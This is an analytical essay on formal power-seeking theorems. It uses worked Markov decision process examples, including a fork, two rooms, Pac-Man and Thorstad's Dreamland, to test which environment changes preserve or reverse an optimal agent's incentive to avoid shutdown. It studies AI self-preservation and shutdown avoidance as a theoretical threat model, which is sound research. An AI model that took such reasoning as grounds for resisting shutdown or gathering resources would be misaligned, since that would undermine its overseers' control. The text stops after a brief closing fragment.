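# Which changes to an environment preserve power-seeking incentives in formal models

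## What the models contain and what counts as changing the environment

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. A machine whose goal is to compute more digits of pi and one whose goal is to make more paperclips can each usually get further by continuing to run and controlling more resources. In the best-known statement of the idea, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) held that some means raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He named five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

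Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's claim concerns a wide range of goals and situations, not all of them, so a single odd goal does not refute it. Assessing the claim requires defining the sets of possible goals and situations from which that range is drawn. For goals, we can list the possible outcomes, treat any assignment of numbers to them as a goal, and ask what most assignments favour. We have no comparable method for situations. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, sees a natural way to spread probability over an agent's desires but "no natural way to parameterise the space of all possible decisions". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that the existing theorems on power-seeking rest on substantial assumptions about the decision an agent faces, so they give only limited support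 to a claim about a wide range of situations.

The situation matters in Bostrom's own examples too. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An agent that arrives after its competitors have secured all the accessible resources may have nothing left to colonise. An agent that calculates digits of pi might cooperate with humans in one situation and destroy them in another where doing so would yield more digits. Even without an agreed list of situations, a researcher can specify one exactly, change one thing in it, and see whether the incentive to seek power remains.

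### A fork with four endings

Most of the theorems model a situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action moves the agent from one state to another, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) leaves the reward function out of the environment in order to vary the goal while holding the environment fixed. It proves that, given certain symmetries in the environment, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown.

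In one small example, the agent starts at a fork where it can go left into a shutdown state or right into a corridor. From the corridor it can enter one of three endings, A, B or C. Shutdown and the three endings are terminal states, which the agent can never leave.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Policies are compared using a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. A policy's visit distribution is its discounted number of visits to each state. With γ = 0.9, the policy "go left" makes 1 visit to the start and then stays in shutdown forever, which counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 visits. The policy "go right, then enter A" makes 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the corridor and 8.1 to A. Each policy's visits add up to 10. A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the visits to that state,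 and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

Suppose a goal gives 9.5 to shutdown, 10 to A and nothing to any other state. At γ = 0.9, going left is worth 85.5 and going to A is worth 81, so shutdown is optimal. With the same goal but a more patient agent, at γ = 0.99, going left is worth 940.5 and going to A is worth 980.1, so survival is optimal. From here on, the agent in the fork is far-sighted, with γ so near 1 that the delay from the corridor hardly matters and the optimal choice is the one that leads to the best ending.

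The set of visit distributions available from a state represents the agent's options there. Turner and colleagues turn this into a measure of power, which they write in capitals. In words, the POWER of a state is the average, over some distribution of goals, of the best value an agent could attain from it, leaving out the reward for being in the state to begin with:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals R of [ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

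Here V\* is the value of an optimal policy for the goal R. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward the agent cannot control. The discounted visits after the first add up to γ / (1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the fraction in front rescales that total to one.

In the fork, let each state's reward be an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in shutdown can only stay there, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. An agent in the corridor can pick the best of three endings, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4. The formula includes no special penalty for shutdown. Ending A also has a POWER of 1/2 once the agent is in it, because the agent can't leave it either.

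These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution rewards only shutdown, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and the corridor has 0. More POWER is also not always better for the agent. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which, with uniform rewards and as γ approaches 1, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The action leading to more POWER is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the other. This is possible because POWER is an average, so a few goals with much to gain can raise it even when going through the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. The example shows that "optimal agents seek power" is not true by definition.

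### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

POWER varies with the distribution of goals, so Turner and colleagues needed a comparison that did not depend on choosing a particular distribution. They start from any goal and permute it, reassigning the same rewards to different states. The set of all goals produced this way is the orbit of the original goal.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, list a whole orbit for a scene from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 there are six permutations:

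| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Two of the six goals favour dying and four favour staying alive. The fork above has one more ending on the side of survival. Four different rewards can fall on its four endings in 24 ways, of which 6 put the highest reward on shutdown and 18 put it elsewhere, a ratio of three to one. (Turner and colleagues permute rewards over every state, corridor included. For a far-sighted agent the shares come out the same.)

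The theorems define "most goals" using such counts. Most goals favour option B over option A if, in every orbit, at least as many goals strictly favour B as strictly favour A. Turner and Tadepalli add a stronger version, in which at least n times as many goals must strictly favour B as strictly favour A; n is 2 in the Pac-Man scene and 3 in the fork. Indifferent goals count for neither side. For example, if two endings in the fork are worth 10 and two are worth 0, there are six ways to assign those values. In three of them shutdown ties with another ending for best, and in the other three survival is strictly better, so three goals favour survival, none favour shutdown, and three are indifferent.

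The comparison counts goals without weighting them by how likely they are. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some goals in an orbit than others. Suppose that each of the two Pac-Man goals favouring death were ten times as likely to arise as each of the other four. The probability that the goal favours death would then be 20/24, although two thirds of the goals still oppose it. The share of goals favouring an outcome is also its probability of being favoured only if every permutation of a goal is equally likely. Tarsney assumes this when he defines a randomly generated goal, to express complete ignorance about what the agent wants. This is a reasonable model of ignorance, but it may not be a reasonable model of how people build agents.

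Two rankings can also each hold for most goals without both holding for most goals. Turner and colleagues make the general point that the goals that form one majority need not be the goals that form another. Suppose there are six endings with different rewards, where one is shutdown, two are behind a left-hand door and three are behind a right-hand door. The right-hand door beats the left for 3/5 of the permutations of those rewards, and the left-hand door beats shutdown for 2/3, but both hold for only 1/3.

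### Kinds of change, and four verdicts

Some changes affect only how an environment is described. Swapping the names of endings A and B leaves every count unchanged, but merging or splitting states can change the counts. The standard tool for analyzing such changes is the MDP homomorphism, which Ravindran and Barto introduced in 2001. It maps one MDP onto another, usually smaller, one while preserving transitions and rewards. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) explains that such a mapping preserves optimal values, and that an optimal policy for the small MDP carries over to the large one. So if a designer splits shutdown into "off with the red light" and "off with the green light", nothing changes for an agent that values the two equally. But the guarantee holds for one reward function at a time and requires the merged states to have equal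 rewards, while an orbit contains goals that reward the red light and not the green. A split that makes no difference to any sensible goal can therefore alter the count.

Recording more information in each state raises the same difficulty. If each state includes a log of the agent's earlier steps, the agent has the same physical choices as before, but an ending that can be reached by two routes becomes two separate endings, and a goal can now depend on which route the agent took.

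Other changes alter what can happen. The right-hand door might open only nine times in ten, or a second agent might lock it. Turner and colleagues allow for chance in their definitions, but they concede that irregular probabilities can make it hard to satisfy the symmetries their results require.

Changing the goals under consideration does not ordinarily count as changing the environment, but the results depend just as much on those goals. Tarsney notes that the theorems from reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) assume an agent that maximises, or has learned to maximise, a discounted sum of the rewards it receives at each step. He instead uses utilities over final outcomes, which need not be sums of per-step rewards. Turner and Tadepalli do not assume optimal choice and require only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that permuting its parameters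 can change what it chooses.

Another change is the move from training to a situation that training did not cover. Many goals may fit an agent's behaviour in training equally well but lead to different behaviour afterwards. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), concluded that an agent with such a goal is "likely to take actions that avoid shutdown in a new situation". Bostrom's pi-calculating agent is an informal example of the same concern, though its goal stays the same while its circumstances change.

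A change preserves the incentive if most goals still favour survival, even by a smaller margin. Blocking ending C, for example, lowers the fork's ratio from 3:1 to 2:1. A change removes the incentive if that majority disappears. If B is blocked too, A and shutdown are each best for half of the permutations. A change reverses the incentive if most goals come to favour the left-hand path instead. This would happen if that path then gained a second ending, such as a standby mode, because it would have two endings against A alone.

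The verdict is undetermined when the count gives no single answer. Suppose that going right leads to a coin toss between A and B, with C closed, and that going left leads to certain shutdown. If a goal gives 10 to one ending and 0 to the other two, two of its three permutations favour the coin toss, with an expected reward of 5 against 0. If a goal gives 10 to two endings and 0 to the third, two of its three permutations favour shutdown, with a certain 10 against an expected 5. The majority favours survival in one orbit and shutdown in the other, so "most goals" favour neither. Tarsney proves more generally that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks every pair of options an agent might face. The verdict is also undetermined when a change merely breaks the conditions of a theorem, because Turner and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for the incentive,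 but not that they are necessary.

### Most goals and one agent

All four verdicts concern what most possible goals favour, not what any one agent does. An agent with the goal in the top row of the Pac-Man table walks into the ghost, however many rows are below it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point about an agent whose values favour shutdown, writing that "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof" (an involution is a permutation that only swaps states in pairs). Thorstad argues that getting from the count to a prediction requires showing that the agent could easily have had the permuted values instead, and the theorems do not model how agents come by their values. Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may still be hard to hit on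 one of the permutations without a bad incentive, which is an engineering claim that their mathematics does not settle.

What would help an agent can also differ from what it will pursue. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well serve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Thorstad makes the same distinction between goal realization, where some means would raise the chances of success, and goal pursuit, where agents actually pursue that means. Even Bostrom was wary of the word "drive", which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had used for such tendencies. Bostrom observed that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

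## Two rooms and a shutdown state: the original theorems

Turner and colleagues illustrate their theorems with an eight-state environment slightly more complex than the fork. From the start, the agent can go up into shutdown, or left or right into a doorway. Each doorway leads to either state of a two-state room, and the agent can never return to the start. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either state, R1 or R2, or cross to the other. The left-hand room, with states L1 and L2, is identical except that the agent cannot stay in L2 and must return to L1 on the next step.

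Let each state's reward again be an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown still has a POWER of 1/2. An agent in R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 pays more, so it collects the higher of two draws on every later step, and its POWER is 2/3. An agent in L1 can do this only half the time. If L2 pays more, the best it can do is alternate, spending steps 1, 3, 5 and so on in L2 and the steps between in L1. So it gets the higher of two draws on odd steps, but on even steps it gets whatever L1 pays, which averages 1/2. Discounting these rewards and rescaling the total gives:

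POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

For a very short-sighted agent this is close to 2/3, because both states of the left-hand room are available on the next step and later rewards barely matter. It falls to about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and tends to 7/12 (about 0.58) as γ approaches 1. At every discount rate above 0, L1 lies strictly between shutdown and R1.

### Copies and swaps

The ordering above holds for one distribution of goals. To get a result for most goals, Turner and colleagues compare the options, meaning the visit distributions available on each side. One set of options contains a copy of another if some permutation of the states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The permutation must be an involution, which only swaps states in pairs.

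In the two-room environment, swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay in L1" into "stay in R1" and "alternate between L1 and L2" into "alternate between R1 and R2". The agent can do both of these on the right, so the options at R1 contain a copy of the options at L1. The options at L1 do not contain a copy of the options at R1, because the agent can settle in two different states on the right but only in L1 on the left.

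The proof uses the same exchange on goals. Suppose that a goal makes going left better than going right. Exchange the rewards of the two doorways, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2. The values of the best options then satisfy:

right after the swap ≥ left before the swap > right before the swap ≥ left after the swap

The first inequality holds because every left-hand option has a copy on the right that, after the swap, collects the rewards the option collected before. The last holds because every left-hand option now collects what its copy collected before. So the swapped goal favours going right. The swap also turns different goals into different goals, so it pairs each goal that favours left with its own goal that favours right. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many goals that favour right as goals that favour left.

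For instance, suppose the agent cares only about its average reward, and L1 gives a reward of 8, L2 gives 4, R1 gives 6 and R2 gives 2. Left is better, by 8 to 6. After the swap, right is better by 8 to 6. Now suppose the rewards are 5 for L1, 9 for L2, 0 for R1 and 10 for R2. Right is better, by 10 to 7, where 7 is the average from alternating between L1 and L2. After the swap, the rewards are 0 for L1, 10 for L2, 5 for R1 and 9 for R2, and right is still better, by 9 to 5. The vote is not tied because goals like this one favour right both before and after the swap.

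Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states this step as a separate short lemma. It requires only one permutation that turns every goal on the losing side into a goal on the winning side. The lemma also covers distributions over goals, where permuting a distribution means permuting every goal in it. A known goal is a distribution with all its weight on one goal. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and "most" becomes a plain inequality, as in the POWER values above.

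### Two results for every discount rate

Under Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions of goals, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. An option is non-dominated if it is strictly the best one for at least one goal at some discount rate. Alternating between R1 and R2 is dominated because it can never beat settling in the better of the two. If s also has a non-dominated option that the swap does not match with a non-dominated option at s′, then it is false that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions, at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. The two states therefore cannot tie in every orbit, but the proposition does not give the size of the majority.

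The condition holds for shutdown because exchanging shutdown with R1 turns "stay in shutdown" into "stay in R1". So for most distributions, R1 has at least as much POWER as shutdown, whether or not the agent is patient.

Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Suppose that the options that begin with action a contain a copy of the options that begin with action a′. The proposition then draws two conclusions, both for every discount rate from 0 to 1, and each with a condition of its own:

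- If the agent cannot return to the present state after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most bounded distributions.
- If no other kind of first move gives access to any state that the agent could reach after a or a′, then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′ for most distributions. (A move with exactly the same transition probabilities as a or a′ counts as the same kind of move.)

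For discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, both reverse claims fail if action a offers an option that has no counterpart under a′ and is non-dominated among all options available from the current state. In the two-room environment, going right meets all of these conditions relative to going left. The extra option is to enter R2 directly and stay there.

Turner and colleagues suggest that the same proposition applies to a robot in a room with a vase. The robot can break an intact vase later but cannot mend a broken one, so breaking it immediately strictly reduces the available options. Under goals that give no weight to the vase, both choices are equally good, so those goals are not counted.

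However, Proposition 6.9 does not cover the initial choice between shutdown and survival. An agent that goes up to shutdown spends every later step in one state, while an agent that goes right spends its first step in the doorway before settling. A permutation can move visit counts from one state to another, but it can't merge the doorway visit into the visits to R1, so the right-hand side contains no copy of shutdown. Turner and colleagues need a different kind of result for that choice.

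### Average reward

That result ignores what happens along the way, because an agent that maximises average reward cares only about the share of time it spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call such a set of shares a recurrent state distribution, shortened here to "destination". The two-room environment has six destinations: shutdown, L1, an even split between L1 and L2, R1, R2, and an even split between R1 and R2 (which is dominated).

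Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of destinations, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same state. It requires that D contain a copy of D′ and that no destination in D or D′ share a state with any remaining non-dominated destination. Without the second condition, swapping D′ with its copy could affect a third option, which might then become the best. If both conditions hold, a destination in D is at least as likely to be optimal as one in D′, for most distributions of goals. If D also has a non-dominated destination with no counterpart in D′, the reverse claim is false.

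Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can settle. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, then under most distributions the best destination is at least as likely to be elsewhere as to be that single state. If it can also reach a third, the reverse claim is false. In the two-room environment, the agent can settle in three states besides shutdown (L1, R1 and R2), so both parts apply to shutdown.

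Both results hold for average reward, but Turner and colleagues do not extend them to optimal choice at discount rates close to 1. Their companion result on POWER does extend, because POWER varies continuously with γ and a strict difference at γ = 1 therefore persists at rates close enough to 1. For optimal choice, the extension can fail. Suppose the fork from the previous section has a corridor of two states, and a goal gives 0 to one state and 1 to every other. If the 0 falls on shutdown, survival is better. If it falls on either corridor state, shutdown is strictly better at any discount rate below 1, because an agent that survives loses a little reward in the corridor. If it falls anywhere else, the two options tie. Two permutations therefore favour shutdown and only one favours survival. Under average reward, the loss in the corridor disappears, so the two permutations that favoured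 shutdown become ties and the one that favours survival is unchanged.

For a goal with a single best ending, a large enough γ gives the same answer as average reward. The threshold depends on the goal, so no single γ below 1 works for all such goals.

The theorem also concerns where an agent ends up and not, in general, which action it takes first. It settles the action when the agent faces a true fork, where two actions lead to sets of destinations that do not overlap. An explainer written for an earlier version of the paper, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives tic-tac-toe as an example. In one position, five moves end the game at once, and a sixth keeps it going with five possible final boards. With independent uniform rewards on the boards and a far-sighted agent, the sixth move is optimal for 50% of goals and each of the others for 10%. Continuing therefore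 beats every way of ending the game taken singly. It only draws level with all five taken together, so it matters what one compares it with. (A note from 2023 at the head of the explainer calls it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.)

### Pac-Man and the three-quarters bound

Turner and colleagues apply Corollary 6.14 to a moment in Pac-Man when a ghost stands just to the player's left. They keep the game's rules but not its score, so a goal can attach any reward to any screen. If the player goes left, he enters a terminal "game over" state, but he can reach thousands of destinations by going in other directions. The corollary implies that most goals have their best destination somewhere other than this particular "game over" state. An agent can pass through an ordinary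 state on its way to another, but it can't leave a terminal one, so an agent whose best destination lies elsewhere must never enter it. Under most goals, it is therefore optimal for average reward not to go left.

This result is about dying immediately. In the paper's version of the game, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the screen, so a death in another corner of the maze is a different terminal state and counts among the alternatives. Some of the goals that count against going left are best met by being eaten later. The explainer instead uses one generic "game over" screen for every death. In that version the argument extends to death in general, since the player can reach thousands of other cycles only by avoiding the ghosts. The two versions differ only in how much detail the final state records. Thorstad's objection to the theorems starts from this sensitivity to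 how one defines the terminal states.

The original corollary guarantees only that at least as many goals in each orbit favour survival as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues asked whether more symmetries in the environment would guarantee a larger majority, and Turner and Tadepalli proved that they do, again for average reward. If a terminal state has n alternatives in which the agent could settle, at least n times as many goals in each orbit favour avoiding that state as favour entering it. Shutdown in the two-room environment has three such alternatives, which raises the guaranteed share from one half of each orbit to three quarters.

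Some orbits meet this bound exactly. Suppose the eight rewards are 0, −1, −3, −7, −15, −31, −63 and −127. The gaps widen so quickly that alternating between L1 and L2 never beats a reward between theirs. Shutdown is then best whenever its reward is higher than those of L1, R1 and R2, which happens in exactly a quarter of the permutations. Other orbits favour survival more strongly. If only one state has a reward, one permutation favours shutdown and four favour survival, because the agent can still collect a reward in L2 on every other step.

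The bound grows with the number of rivals. Turner and Tadepalli suggest, without calculating the figure, that perhaps only one goal in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

### Altering the two rooms

Renaming the states doesn't change the result here either. If L1 becomes "kitchen" and R1 becomes "garage", the swap exchanges the kitchen with the garage and the proof still holds.

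Enlarging the larger side also preserves the result, as long as the old options remain. If the right-hand room gains a state R3, with its own loop, paths to and from R1 and R2, and access from the right-hand doorway, the room still contains a copy of the left-hand options, so both propositions still apply. The POWER of R1 under uniform rewards rises from 2/3 to 3/4, whatever the discount rate. There are now four alternatives to shutdown, so at least four fifths of each orbit favour avoiding it for average reward. Adding a loop to L2 instead removes the tendency to go right, because each room then contains a copy of the other, and exactly as many goals favour left as favour right in every orbit. It also strengthens the tendency to avoid shutdown, because L2 becomes a fourth alternative.

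The location of the addition can affect whether Proposition 6.9 applies. If a second doorway stands behind the first on the right, the agent reaches R1 and R2 one step later than it would reach L1 and L2. The left-hand options then no longer have exact copies on the right, so the proposition does not apply. Theorem 6.13 still applies because the extra step does not change average reward.

Adding an option also does not help an agent that cannot find it. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which a left-hand state leads to two endings, each reached by half of an astronomically large set of actions. A right-hand state leads to three endings, but two of them are each reached by only one action. Under uniform rewards, an optimal agent has more POWER on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). An agent that learns by trying actions at random would almost certainly discover only one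 ending on the right, so its figures are 1/2 on the right and 2/3 on the left. The copy condition counts every option that exists, so it wrongly ranks the right-hand state higher for this agent.

A side route, such as a hatch from the start straight to R1, is more disruptive. The agent can now reach the right-hand room by a first move that is neither "left" nor "right", which violates the second condition of Proposition 6.9. The condition excludes this case because the swap would turn the hatch to R1 into a hatch to L1, which doesn't exist.

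In this case, the following counts hold at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Among goals that reward a single state, the left-hand door is optimal for three, those that reward its doorway, L1 or L2. The right-hand door is optimal for only two, those that reward its doorway or R2, because an agent that wants R1 gets there sooner through the hatch. Among goals that reward every state but one, the right-hand door is better when the unrewarded state is the left-hand doorway or L1, and the left-hand door is better when it is the right-hand doorway. The doors tie for the rest, so this orbit favours the right-hand door by two to one. The two orbits disagree, so neither door is favoured by most goals.

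The hatch leaves the value of one particular way of reaching the right-hand room undetermined, but the room is no less attractive as a destination. Theorem 6.13 still applies to the two rooms, and the corollary still applies to shutdown. The explainer illustrates this with air travel. Driving to the nearest airport is the first step towards most places on Earth, unless one owns a private jet that can fly from anywhere.

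Random transitions can break the copy condition without removing the incentive. Suppose that trying to stay in L1 works nine times in ten, and otherwise the agent slips into L2 and has to come back. An agent that always tries to stay will spend 10/11 of its time in L1 and 1/11 in L2. The right-hand room, where staying always works, offers no such split, and relabelling states cannot turn 10/11 and 1/11 into 1 and 0. Theorem 6.13 therefore no longer covers the choice between the rooms. The copy condition would still hold if the agent also slipped from R1 into R2 at the same rate.

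The swap still works for average reward. Whatever mixture of L1 and L2 the agent gets on the left, its average reward is no higher than the better of the two. After the swap, the agent can get that better reward all the time in the right-hand room. So most goals still favour the right, and a proof that did not require an exact copy would show this. The guarantee about shutdown weakens because the agent can no longer settle in L1. That leaves two states besides shutdown where it can settle, so the guaranteed share of goals that favour avoiding shutdown falls from three quarters to two thirds.

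Chance can overturn the majority, as it did in the previous section's coin toss, which produced opposite majorities in two orbits. So when irregular probabilities break the copy condition, we have to count again. Turner and colleagues list "almost similar" sets of destinations as a problem for future work.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

Moving to a state with less POWER can be optimal for most goals, although the two-room environment might suggest otherwise. In the example mentioned earlier, the action leading to more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. In one layout that produces these figures, the agent can go north to a state with its own loop, or north-east to a junction that leads to two endings. From the northern state it can also walk on to the junction. The northern state therefore gives access to three places to settle and has a POWER of 3/4 as γ approaches 1, while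 the junction gives access to two and has a POWER of 2/3.

Suppose the northern loop gives a reward of 6 per step and the two endings give 10 and 3. A far-sighted agent wants the ending worth 10. If it goes north first, it arrives one step later and receives 6 instead of 10 for that step, so it gives up about 4 units of reward for an option it won't use. Going north loses reward whenever one of the two endings has the highest reward, which is two thirds of the time. It is worthwhile only when the northern loop has the highest reward. Turner captions the drawing of this environment "Power-seeking is not necessarily convergently instrumental."

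The skew of the rewards can produce a similar result. The explainer describes a small environment where the agent chooses between a state with no further choices and a state with one further choice. It reports that, at a certain discount rate, the great majority of goals favour the state with no choices when rewards are drawn from a distribution where high values are common and low ones rare. The route with a choice collects several rewards in sequence, and a weighted average of several draws has fewer extreme values than a single draw. Turner and colleagues compare POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to a median, and these two measures can disagree just as a mean and a median can.

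The detour does not contradict Theorem 6.13, since the two actions do not lead to separate sets of destinations. Everything the agent can reach by going north-east it can also reach by going north. For average reward, going north is therefore never worse. Under uniform rewards, it is strictly better for a third of goals and equally good for the other two thirds. At discount rates just below 1, going north-east is better for all the goals that were tied, because the extra step in going north now lowers the return. If one side of a fork leads to shutdown, the other side cannot be a longer route to the same place, so this kind of detour cannot arise.

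## Replacing the shutdown state with many harmless states

In every variation so far, shutdown has been a single state. In Thorstad's Dreamland problem, a designer replaces the shutdown state of the two-room environment with a network of states called Dreamland. From any state in Dreamland, the agent can move to any other in one step or stay where it is, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state represents some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

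Dreamland needs only three states to offer more options than either room. Suppose the agent enters at D0 and can stay there or go on to D1 or D2. Swapping the right-hand doorway with D0, R1 with D1 and R2 with D2 turns every option on the right into an option in Dreamland. For example, "pass through the doorway and settle in R2" becomes "enter at D0 and settle in D2". The same swap does not turn every Dreamland option into an option on the right, because the agent can stay at D0 forever but cannot stay in the doorway. Proposition 6.9 therefore implies that, for most distributions of goals, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as going right, at every discount rate. The same holds for Dreamland against the left-hand room, which offers less than the right.

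This result covers more discount rates than the one it overturns. Turner and colleagues' result about avoiding shutdown holds for average reward, but here the copy is exact, because Dreamland has an entry state to match the doorway. (Thorstad also derives the avoidance of ordinary shutdown from Proposition 6.9, for any discount rate, and this does not follow. Take a goal that gives 0 to one of the eight states and 1 to the rest. At any rate strictly between 0 and 1, one permutation favours the left-hand room over shutdown, and two favour shutdown over the left-hand room. His argument about Dreamland does not depend on this step.)

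Dreamland is consistent with the theorems, since an agent that enters it is keeping its options open. With independent uniform rewards, an agent in a nine-state Dreamland can move immediately to the best of the nine states, so its POWER is 9/10, compared with 2/3 in R1. But the agent now keeps its options open by going where the designers wanted it to go.

### One shutdown state against nine

The arithmetic is simpler in the fork, which has endings A, B and C on the right and Dreamland's k states on the left. If all the rewards differ, a far-sighted agent goes to the ending with the highest reward. Across the permutations of a goal, each of the 3 + k endings has the highest reward equally often. The agent therefore avoids Dreamland in 3/(3 + k) of the permutations, unless something forces the k states to have the same reward.

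| States in Dreamland | Share avoiding it, separate rewards | Share avoiding it, one shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 297 | 1/100 | 3/4 |

If each harmless state has its own reward, replacing shutdown with three such states removes the incentive to avoid it, and replacing it with nine reverses the incentive. Nine states contain three separate copies of the set A, B and C, so by Turner and Tadepalli's result, at least three times as many goals in every orbit strictly favour Dreamland as strictly favour survival. The ratio is higher in some orbits. For example, if two of the twelve endings are worth 10 and the rest nothing, there are 66 ways to assign the rewards, of which 36 favour Dreamland, 3 favour survival and 27 are ties.

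In the last column, a goal assigns only four numbers, one to Dreamland as a whole and one each to A, B and C, so the count is the same as for a single shutdown state.

Splitting a state has this effect only if the agent can choose among the pieces. Suppose a machine shows one of nine coloured lights, picked at random, when it shuts down. An agent that shuts down can then expect only the average reward of the nine final states. If a goal rewards a single ending, nine of its twelve permutations still favour shutdown. If a goal gives 0 to a single ending and 10 to the rest, nine permutations favour survival and three are ties. Most permutations favour shutdown in the first orbit and survival in the second, so neither option is favoured in every orbit. With independent uniform rewards, shutting down is optimal for about 14% of goals, compared with 25% for a single shutdown state. Thorstad's network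 is fully connected, so his agent can choose among the pieces.

### Merging states for a single goal

Computer scientists devised exact tests for whether several states can be treated as one, so that they could shrink large problems. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that splits groups of states only until the members of each group behave alike. Solving the smaller MDP, which has one state per group, then solves the original.

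Researchers call this kind of equivalence bisimulation. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states are equivalent if every action meets two conditions:

- It gives the same immediate reward in both states.
- For each group of equivalent states, it has the same total probability of leading into that group from both states.

The second condition restricts only the total, so an action may lead to D3 from one state and D8 from the other, as long as D3 and D8 are in the same group.

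Suppose a goal gives 6 per step to all nine Dreamland states, 10 to A, 3 to B and 0 to C. The nine states meet both conditions, so we can merge them into one terminal state worth 6 per step. At γ = 0.9, being in Dreamland is worth 60 both before and after the merger, and a far-sighted agent heads for A in either case. If we now raise the reward of D7 to 11, D7 no longer matches the other eight states, which still match one another. The smallest accurate model then has two Dreamland states, and the agent enters Dreamland to reach D7.

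Bisimulation compares actions by name, so it cannot merge some states even when merging them looks harmless. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a square grid with a goal, symmetrical about one diagonal. Going east from a square on one side of the diagonal is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. Dean and Givan's method cannot merge the two squares, because "east" in one does not match "east" in the other. A homomorphism can, because it maps state-action pairs and so may rename the actions differently in each state. It must still preserve rewards and the probabilities of moving into each group of merged states.

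To carry an optimal policy back to the larger model, Ravindran and Barto divide each action's probability equally among the original actions that map to it. In the merged Dreamland, the only action is to stay. In the larger model, the agent instead moves to each of the nine states with probability 1/9, which doesn't reduce its reward because it gets 6 in every state.

### Counting goals after a merger

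A merger can be exact for one goal and wrong for others in its orbit, as with the red and green shutdown lights. The earlier goal gives a reward of 6 to nine of the twelve endings and rewards of 10, 3 and 0 to the other three. Its orbit contains 1,320 goals, one for each way to distribute those rewards. Only six of them give 6 to every state in Dreamland, so merging Dreamland into a single state is exact for those six and wrong for the other 1,314. The reward of 10 falls in Dreamland in 990 of the 1,320 goals, or three quarters.

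If we merge the states first, the goal has four rewards (6, 10, 3 and 0) and 24 permutations, of which 18 favour survival. The other six assign 10 to Dreamland. In the unmerged model, each of those six corresponds to a goal that assigns 10 to nine states, and no such goal is in the original orbit. Merging leaves the best choice unchanged for every goal that gives the merged states equal reward, but it changes the count because it changes which goals are permutations of one another.

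For the same reason, we cannot keep all twelve endings, consider only goals that give all nine Dreamland states the same reward, and then apply the theorems as they stand. Their proofs pair goals by swapping rewards between states. Swapping the rewards of D1 and A gives D1 a different reward from the other eight Dreamland states, so the resulting goal falls outside the restricted set. We therefore have to merge the nine states before counting.

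### Thorstad's dilemma

Thorstad argues that Dreamland poses a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then the threat is not durable, because designers could remove it by teaching agents about Dreamland. They might instead reply that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he thinks it abandons the counting argument. If a large network can replace the shutdown state without much change in behaviour, then we can infer little about whether agents will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. In an earlier version of the argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that we lose access to most of the theorems' results once we start discussing how agents evaluate states.

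Accepting the reversal does not, I think it is fair to say on the model's own terms, yield much of a fix.

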